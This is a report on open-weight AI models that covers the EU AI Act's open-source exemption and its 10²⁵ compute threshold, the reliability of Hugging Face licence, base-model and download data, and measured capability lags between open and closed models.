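| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
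| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

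The copyright and training-data duties remain because a developer can publish a model's weights without revealing what it trained the model on or whether it respected copyright. The developer's copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from having their work used. The training-data summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

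### Which models qualify

Kalra points out that the AI Act doesn't explicitly define open source, so the Commission's guidelines matter a great deal. They require a suitable licence, no charge for the model, and publication of certain information.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. It may require people to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. The developer may also verify users' identities for security, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

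- limits to non-commercial or research use
- bans on redistributing the model or its components
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users
- requirements to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Bans on harmful uses are harder to classify. One paragraph of the guidelines rules out any restriction on use beyond credit and sharing terms, but another allows restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

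The next table applies these criteria to licences described earlier. The results are inferences from the guidelines and not decisions by the Commission.

| Model | Relevant term | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | No restrictions on use | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy | Probably |
| BLOOM | Bans on harmful uses | Only if every ban is proportionate |
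| Kimi K2 | Very large products must display the model's name | Arguable |
| Llama 2 | Companies with over 700 million users must ask Meta | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Products with over 100 million users need another licence | No |

Kimi K2 is a difficult case because the guidelines allow a developer to require credit but disallow restrictions based on the number of users.

Even a model with a suitable licence loses the exemption if the developer charges for it. Charging includes letting academics use a model free while businesses pay, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on a website that charges or carries paid advertisements. A developer may sell optional services, including a premium version, so it can charge for hosted access to a model that people can also download free. Collecting personal data counts as charging unless the developer uses the data strictly for security.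 Llama 4 could therefore fail to qualify even if its licence were suitable, because Meta collects personal information from people who want the model.

The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. The usage information covers the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what people need to build it into a product. An exempt developer therefore still has to publish some of what it would otherwise give to business customers.

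The Open Source AI Definition is stricter than the EU AI Act's open-source exemption about training code, data and limits on use, so gpt-oss-120b does not meet the definition but probably qualifies for the exemption.

### Where the exemption stops

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread widely. The Act associates this risk with the most capable models. The European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open-source models help research and economic growth and that their developers are already transparent, but neither reason makes a dangerous model safer. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure.

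Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold, even if training hasn't finished. The developer can contest the classification by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safety measures.

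Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several open-weight models:

| Model | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 42% |

All four models are below the threshold on these estimates, but the margins are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. Epoch AI rates its estimate for Kimi K2.5 "Likely", which allows for an error of up to a factor of 10. The Commission expects developers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

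The legal count of training computation may also be higher than an outsider's estimate. If a developer trains a model on text generated by another model and keeps that text private, it must include the computation used to generate the text. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. But if it trains a small model to imitate a large one, it needn't count the computation used to train the large one.

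Larger models appeared in mid-2026. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reported the launch in July of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. About 104 billion are active at each step, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese account of how Moonshot trained it. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, but the rule of six operations per active parameter per piece of text shows how much it would take to reach the threshold:

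10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 × 10¹² pieces of text

K3 would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations if Moonshot trained it on about 16 trillion tokens. By the same rule, Epoch AI's estimate for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, is equivalent to about 18 trillion tokens. Training K3 on that many would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so K3 is probably over the threshold, though only Moonshot has the figures to confirm it. If it is over, Moonshot can't use the open-source exemption, whatever the licence, unless it persuades the Commission that K3 isn't among the most advanced models. That would be awkward to argue because, as Reuters reported, Moonshot advertised K3's performance as close to that of Anthropic's Fable.

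Training compute is an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, five times as many as DeepSeek V3.2. Yet DeepSeek V3.2 scores 146 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, compared with 126 for that version of GPT-4. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models without reaching the threshold, so the Commission will have to rely more on its power to designate models individually.

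### Who benefits from the exemption

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned in their 2024 paper that the exemption rewards open-washing. It gives companies a legal as well as a marketing reason to call a model open source while disclosing as little as possible about it.

The Commission's guidelines partly address this warning. Llama 2's licence doesn't qualify under them, regardless of what Meta calls the model. But a company can still qualify by publishing weights under a permissive licence while disclosing very little about how it made the model. Such a company doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation on training and testing that regulators could otherwise request. Kalra argues that regulators can't assess a model's risks when its developer withholds key parts in this way.

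DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights but did badly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the Commission's claim that such developers are already transparent is also doubtful.

The argument for the exemption is that light duties keep small and non-profit developers publishing. A non-profit that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay for documentation or a European representative, so it might not release the model in Europe, or at all. Researchers and small companies that depend on free models would then lose more than regulators gained from the paperwork.

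Some developers would plausibly stop publishing their models without the exemption, but the guidelines support this only with a general statement about research, innovation and growth, and don't estimate how many would stop. Many of the smallest developers don't need the exemption anyway, because the Commission set the 10²³ threshold partly to leave out models that academics and non-profits train purely for research. The exemption matters mainly for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, which also include models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

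Limiting the exemption to non-profits and small companies would keep most of the benefit and remove much of the reward for open-washing. Large developers could still qualify by publishing their training code and a full description of their data. A limit based on size would fit the rest of the Act, which already makes some allowances for small companies. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent changes, the EU has extended those allowances to somewhat larger firms.

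### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

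The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). The Commission hasn't published the full list, so it isn't clear how many developers of open-weight models received a request. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Such a company could use it to complain if a developer wrongly claimed the exemption and didn't provide documentation.

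Asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Neither the statement nor the request tested the open-source exemption.

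Uuk also describes an open letter in which three policy organisations complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures. Without that capacity, the Commission would have to rely heavily on Moonshot's own figures to decide whether Kimi K3 is over the threshold.

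The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, didn't change the exemption or the 10²⁵ threshold. The official texts of Articles 51 and 53, which mark any passages the package altered, show no changes to either. Among other things, the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.

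The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Lowering it to 5 × 10²⁴ would bring in Kimi K2.5, by Epoch AI's estimate. Raising it to 10²⁶ would almost certainly put Kimi K3 below it, and Moonshot could then claim the exemption if K3 met the other conditions.

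## How reliable the catalogues' records and usage counts are

Catalogues depend on developers' own statements as much as the European Commission does. On Hugging Face, whoever uploads a model fills in its licence and base model, and can leave either blank. The site records downloads automatically, but the counts don't show how much a model is used. A download for an automated test counts the same as one that leads to a service with a million users.

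### Missing and misleading licences

On Hugging Face, 65.0% of models have no recognisable licence tag, according to a count cited in *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). Popular models have better records. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, trained annotators examined 2,875 of the most downloaded models. Models with undocumented licences accounted for 31.2% of the sample's downloads in 2025, up from 17.3% in the years up to 2022.

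Models labelled with a permissive licence often lack the documents that the licence requires. Permissive licences usually require people who pass a model on to include the licence text and a copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and the notice. Among applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 74.2% had both. They warn that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence. The risk seems modest when the developer owns everything in the model, because the label shows that the developer intends to allow reuse.

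The risk is greater when a model includes other people's work. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 GitHub applications use, is labelled Apache 2.0. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three require derivatives to keep the same terms. The study traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3% of them included at least one item without a declared licence. Where all three items had labels, permissive terms survived to the end of the chain 95.1% of the time. Each category of restrictive licence survived in fewer than 7% of chains.

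These percentages describe an unusual group of models, since only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. A few datasets also appear in thousands of chains, and the most used tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the links from an unlicensed dataset to a model with a definite licence. Losing a licence label along the chain doesn't always mean the licence was broken, because courts are still deciding when developers may train on material without permission.

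Estimates of how often applications violate a model's licence depend heavily on the rules used to count violations. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 362,424 links between models and applications and judged that 35.5% violated the model's licence. The rate was 3.2% under the European Commission's licence-compatibility rules and 1.1% under the rules from an earlier study. Those older rules were designed for ordinary software and don't cover the restrictions in licences written for AI models. In 84.9% of the violations, the model had one of these AI licences and the application had a permissive one. But an application's licence may cover only its own code, which might download the model from Hugging Face rather than include it. The 35.5% figure is therefore better evidence that applications' licences leave out the models' restrictions than that a third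 of these developers are breaking the law.

Licence restrictions also disappear when people build one model from another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models and found that licences tend to become less restrictive from parent to child. Llama 3 licences, for example, tend to appear earlier in a family tree than Apache 2.0 licences. Someone who filters Hugging Face for permissive licences could therefore pick a derivative of Llama whose uploader had no right to drop Meta's conditions.

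### Undeclared base models

Parentage records are worse than licence records. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no model card or one that said nothing useful about the model's origin. Even the informative cards often named only the original ancestor. After reading 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent, or at most about a fifth of all the models.

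Hugging Face still doesn't verify the base-model field, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). The paper also cites a finding from the research behind *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) that more than 60% of models have no documented parentage.

One remedy for missing entries is to estimate them. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models. More than half of the fields for the licence, and for how the developer had adapted the parent model, were empty. They trained software to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file. With these predictions, they could follow each adaptation in 131,788 family lines, up from 31,795. The share of licence patterns with incompatible terms rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%,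 which suggests that the undocumented models have much the same licence problems as the others. However, the software learned from models with complete records, so its predictions may simply repeat the patterns in those records.

Comparing weights is more direct, because a derivative's weights usually stay close to its parent's. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that it had built on Qwen. The group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it.

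Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA to make checks of a model's parentage routine. It compares a small sample of a model's weights with those of known base models, which takes about two minutes for a seven-billion-parameter model. In a test on 15 models, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The test was small, and the method can't detect when a model learned from another model's answers without copying its weights. But a catalogue could run this check on new entries and flag any whose weights contradict the uploader's stated base model.

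### Lists that fall behind

Catalogues with human reviewers avoid some of these errors but are slow to add new models. On 27 August 2026, the European Open Source AI Index still listed GLM-5 as the base model for the GLM family, and its only Kimi entry was for K2.5. Epoch AI's table from May already included GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, and Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 in July. The August date on the index's page is misleading because it records when software generated the list. The website's content had last changed on 10 July.

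An old entry may still describe the old model correctly, but readers may assume it also applies to the new version, whose terms can be different.

The workload makes delays hard to avoid. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable releases on Hugging Face between 16 June and 14 July 2026, or about one every two days. Assessing them all on the European index's 12 features would take 180 judgements, each backed by evidence. Some facts are also unavailable however long reviewers look. Thirteen of the index's 123 entries give the base model as "unknown", "unspecified" or "undisclosed", and two others name one with a question mark, which is at least clearer than leaving the field blank.

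### What counts as a download

Lambert and Brand use downloads as their main measure of which models people adopt. They define a download as any request for a model's files on Hugging Face, including requests from software. A company whose servers fetch the same model every morning therefore adds a download each day, while a company that copies the model once and serves millions of customers from that copy adds only one.

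Lambert and Brand's totals combine two sets of data. Hugging Face supplied historical figures from November 2023 to early July 2025 for six leading developers: Meta, Alibaba's Qwen team, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. Since July 2025, Lambert and Brand's program has recorded every public model's total each day. They add the monthly increases in these recorded totals to the historical figures.

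They filtered only the historical data for suspicious spikes, using the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of a model's daily counts. Suppose the middle half of the counts fell between 1,000 and 1,400, a range of 400. With their multiplier of 2.5, the usual version of this test would treat any day above 2,400 downloads as an outlier:

1,400 + (2.5 × 400) = 2,400

Lambert and Brand say the filter substantially improved the historical data. The later data lack it, so the totals might exclude a burst of automated requests from 2024 but would include an identical one from 2026.

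Automated requests are a particular problem for small models, which programmers often use to test their software. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automated tests download Meta's tiny OPT-125M each time they run. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, are also becoming a direct source of traffic, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's mid-year report.

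*Economies of Open Intelligence* filters out automated downloads more strictly, partly because its researchers had access to Hugging Face's internal logs. It counts at most one download per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For many comparisons it also ignores downloads of models more than a year old, on the theory that old testing software makes most of them. This last rule probably removes some real use, since many people set up an open model once and never replace it, as Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*.

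Both studies also leave out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope, so they may understate the use of models that people mainly get elsewhere. Neither can show which models companies run privately after copying the weights.

### The Chinese lead is mostly Qwen's

By March 2026, Lambert and Brand had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. These add up to about 2.04 billion, the total they give in their results. Elsewhere they say the models on their list had more than 3 billion downloads over the same period, but they don't explain the difference.

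Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025, just as the data source changed. The lead grew from 23 million at the start of August to 428 million by March, so nearly all of it comes from the unfiltered period. Automated spikes could account for the whole lead only if they added over 400 million more downloads to the Chinese total than to the American one. That seems unlikely, but smaller distortions could still have exaggerated the lead.

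The Chinese lead in downloads depends on one company. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about 82% of the Chinese total. All other Chinese models together had roughly 208 million, less than half of the 476 million for Meta's Llama.

Small models account for much of Qwen's download total. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Automated testing inflates counts most for models of this size. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. That share is a better guide to whose models power demanding applications than the overall total is.

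### Comparing models of the same size and age

Raw totals favour small models and those that have been available for longer. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric corrects for both by comparing a model with others of its size at the same number of days after release:

score = the model's downloads ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

The score uses the tenth-ranked model as its baseline because a few extremely successful models would distort an average. A score above 1 means that a model is doing better than the tenth-ranked one did at the same age.

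In the class from 100 to 250 billion parameters, the published scores imply that the tenth-ranked model had about 475,000 downloads after 90 days. At that age, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 10.3 million and MiniMax M2.1 had 372,000:

gpt-oss-120b: 10,300,000 ÷ 475,000 ≈ 21.7

MiniMax M2.1: 372,000 ÷ 475,000 ≈ 0.78

Because the score corrects for size, a small model needs far more downloads than a large one to score as high. After 60 days, gpt-oss-120b had 6.5 million downloads and scored 13.7, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million and scored 4.1.

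The metric doesn't correct for growth in total downloads, which rose sixfold in Lambert and Brand's data in the year to March 2026. New models therefore have an advantage over older ones, such as the 2024 Mistral models in gpt-oss-120b's comparison group, which came out when people were downloading far less. This advantage can't explain the gap between gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2.1, which came out within months of each other, but it makes a score only slightly above 1 unimpressive for a recent model.

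One result also conflicts with another part of the same report. Lambert and Brand describe DeepSeek V3.2 as underperforming, with 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a score of 0.59. But their list of the most downloaded models, from 23 May 2026, shows 16 million downloads for V3.2, which was then less than 180 days old. Either its downloads rose about 25-fold in less than three months or the two figures count different things. With 16 million downloads, it would have scored nearly 15, among the best results for a model of its size.

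### Derivatives and tokens

Derivatives are evidence that somebody used a model after downloading it. Chinese models' share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, and Qwen accounted for almost all of that 70%. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by the base-model tag, so these shares cover only derivatives whose makers declared a parent. If people who adapt Qwen are more careful about tagging than people who adapt Llama, Qwen's measured share is too high. Spam also got through the filters in June 2024 and distorted that month's figures.

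Derivative counts also depend on the counting rule. In its spring 2026 report, Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen models, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. The difference of roughly 87,000 is larger than the total of 82,506 derivatives for Google in Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research.

Counts of the tokens a model processes measure use more directly than downloads do. Lambert and Brand obtained token counts from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many models. Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by open models there rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. This supports the trend in downloads, but the ranking of model developers is quite different. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens and Xiaomi had 27.2%.

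Xiaomi's share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model it had released the month before. The model's Hugging Face downloads were not comparably high. A hosting company needs to download such a model only once to offer it to thousands of customers, most of whom couldn't run it themselves. Download counts therefore miss much of the use of very large models.

OpenRouter's data covers only the ten most used open models each month, so Meta's recorded share fell to zero in August 2025 when no Llama model made the top ten. Llama still accounted for 11% of new derivatives the following February. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected OpenRouter as a data source because the service has a limited range of users and models, and its figures are skewed towards models that aren't available through other services.

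Lambert concedes that downloads are "obviously very noisy" but says almost every other measure of adoption follows the same trends, especially for the United States and China. The evidence supports him on the direction of change, but the measures can point in opposite directions for individual developers, as they do for Xiaomi and Meta.

### How the results compare with Hugging Face's own

Hugging Face's spring report says that Chinese models received 41% of downloads over the past year. The American share was 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. *Economies of Open Intelligence* puts both countries far lower, at 17.1% and 15.8%, mainly because it lists individual users and international online groups separately. Together these had more than half of the downloads. Comparing only the two countries removes most of the disagreement:

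| Source | What it counts | Period | China | United States | China's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | One download per user per day, for models under a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads across the site | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| Lambert and Brand | Requests for about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | 61% |

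All three sources show China ahead, but by very different margins. Lambert and Brand's list leaves out image generators and older kinds of language model, which helps explain why China's lead is larger there. Their figures also extend slightly later, into a period when Qwen was growing quickly. The first two sources show a narrow Chinese lead across AI as a whole, but the lead is much clearer among recent language models.

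Many people also download copies of models that someone else has converted to run on ordinary computers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that three groups that specialise in repackaging models received over 22% of the recent downloads it counted. The paper sometimes credits these downloads to the repackager and sometimes to the developer of the base model. Either choice is defensible, but a catalogue needs to state which it uses, because crediting the base model requires a record of which model each copy was made from, and many uploaders leave that blank.

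Even Hugging Face's own summaries need checking. Its spring report says the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which shares several authors with that report, gives the same percentage for 2,875 models, those that ranked in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. The spring report probably attributes the larger group's share to just 200 models, which would make downloads look far more concentrated than they are.

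## How far open models trail closed ones

People describe the gap between open-weight and closed models in two ways. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The score gap is the difference between the best closed score and the best open-weight score on a given day. A company choosing a model needs the score gap, which shows how much ability it would give up by picking an open one. The lag helps people prepare for the day when anyone can download a model that does what only closed models can do now.

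Estimates of the current lag published since October 2025 range from three to ten months. Researchers who agree about the scores can still get different lags because they use different tests and define catching up differently.

### Working out the gap for Kimi K2.6

The full name of Epoch AI's capability index, which it builds from many benchmarks, or standard tests, is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about 14 months older, scores 130. These six models come from the May 2026 table:

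| Model | Type | Release date | ECI score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | Closed | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | 146.9 to 157.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8 to 161.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1 to 165.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | Open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |
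| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest score of any open-weight model in the full table. Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass that score, so on the day Moonshot released K2.6 the lag was:

18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 = 153 days, or about five months

No closed model with a score reached that level earlier. But two strong closed models from the summer of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, have no score in the table. If either would have scored above 151.6, the lag was about nine months.

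The best closed model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a score gap of:

157.7 − 151.6 = 6.1 points

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the score gap rose to 7.8 points. The lag hardly changed, because closed models had passed K2.6's level months before. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, while the score gap changes abruptly whenever an open or closed model sets a new record.

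Another measure of the lag is how long open-weight models took to match a particular closed model. They took eight and a half months to match GPT-5, since K2.6 was the first to reach 150. (Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had missed by less than a tenth of a point two weeks earlier.) This figure and the five-month figure are both correct. They differ because the best closed score barely rose between August and November 2025 and then jumped by three points, so K2.6 overtook GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro but fell short of a model released only weeks after GPT-5 Pro.

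For planning, it is usually more useful to measure how long open-weight models take to match a given closed model. Nobody can measure this yet for the newest closed models, because no open-weight model has matched them. Most published estimates therefore measure how long ago closed models reached the level of the best open-weight model.

The confidence intervals make the five-month figure much less certain. If K2.6's true score were 148.4, at the bottom of its interval, it would be weaker than GPT-5 and the lag would be eight and a half months. If it were 159.3, K2.6 would have outscored every closed model released before it, and there would be no lag.

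That range is too wide, though, because it comes from varying K2.6's score while holding all the others fixed. The intervals of the recent models in the table all extend further above the estimate than below it, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is shared. If K2.6's true score is higher than its estimate, Gemini 3 Pro's probably is too, and the order of the two might not change.

### Epoch AI's averages

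Epoch AI measures the lag by comparing models in pairs. It repeatedly redraws its set of benchmark results at random, with some results appearing more than once and others dropping out, and recalculates every model's score each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the redrawn sets. Epoch AI did this for the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months.

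The 5% rule is lenient toward open-weight models, because a model that loses to a closed rival in 94 of 100 redrawn sets still counts as level with it. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

The score gap averaged 8 points over the same period, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the gap can be converted into time:

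8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

This is much closer to the strict figure than to the headline one. Six months is the better estimate of when open-weight models usually match a closed score, rather than when they might plausibly have matched it.

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months and the score gap at about 7 points. The change from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one five months, and the choice of rule alone changes the result by two months.

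Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This differs from the gap between open and closed models, because American companies such as OpenAI and Meta have published weights, while the Chinese company Alibaba kept its Qwen3.7-Max closed in May 2026. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, Qwen3.7-Max scores 153.2, slightly more than Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which came out a month later. Judging a Chinese developer only by its published weights may therefore overstate how far it trails American ones.

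### Public and private tests

Training on a benchmark's questions, or on similar ones, can raise a model's score more than it improves the model's general ability. This is easy with a public benchmark but harder with a private one, whose questions the testers don't publish.

A 2026 study compared how far open-weight models trail closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open-weight model passing the same one. They typically set a threshold at every 5%, and measured about 110 lags in total. The current lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. On both kinds, it had been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

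The gap measured on private tests may be somewhat too large. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some closed developers may also have had access to questions from a few of the tests that count as private. Finally, the first model to pass a threshold tends to have had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because testers usually try more of them.

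None of these problems obviously accounts for a four-month difference. Epoch AI also accepts that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and says its own estimate may be too low partly for this reason. A plausible cause is that developers of open-weight models work harder to raise scores on public benchmarks.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that Chinese developers have more reason to care about benchmarks because they want people to see them as always just behind the best closed models. But Lambert thinks it would be naive to credit their success to this alone. Open-weight models are far behind on a few unusual tests and unexpectedly strong on many others. Lambert finds them less robust in use, for example with very long documents, and has to restart them more often during long tasks.

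The lag measured on private benchmarks is probably the better guide to the lag on a company's own tasks, because no developer has trained a model on those tasks. The lag on real work could be even longer, because developers of closed models see more of what paying customers need, and because even private benchmarks usually consist of tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest to train on.

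### One advance, three answers

The measured lag between open and closed models depends on the choice of tasks, even when everyone measures the same event. One example is the time open-weight developers took to match OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, which was the first widely used model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that require careful thought about unfamiliar data. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses reasoning tests that were well known at the time, including a mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

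| Test | First open-weight model to catch up | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, by the May 2026 scores | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Reasoning tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues | The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 months |
| WeirdML | None by the time of writing | More than 11 months |

The WeirdML figure isn't strictly comparable, because it covers the advance made by o1 and o1-preview together. Open-weight models took about seven months to match the full version of o1 on the ECI. Even so, someone relying only on the ECI in January 2025 would have concluded that open developers had matched OpenAI's new method, while someone relying only on WeirdML that August would have concluded the opposite.

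Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history of language models, because developers eventually master each one and people stop using it. They divide the history into three eras and run a different set of tests for each:

- The early scaling era, from 2022 to 2024, has tests of school mathematics, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice knowledge.
- The reasoning era, from 2024 to 2025, has the tests in the table above.
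- The agentic era, from 2025 onwards, has tests in which models write software, do research online and carry out other long tasks.

Within each era, they set the best result to 100 and give the benchmarks equal weight in the average. They conclude that open-weight models catch up with each era's first important closed model in half the time it took in the era before. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

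This trend rests on three points, and small choices can shift each one. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because most experts do, although GPT-5.2, released less than three weeks later, did better on their tests. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so if the era started with that model, the lag would still have fallen from 8.5 months, but not by half.

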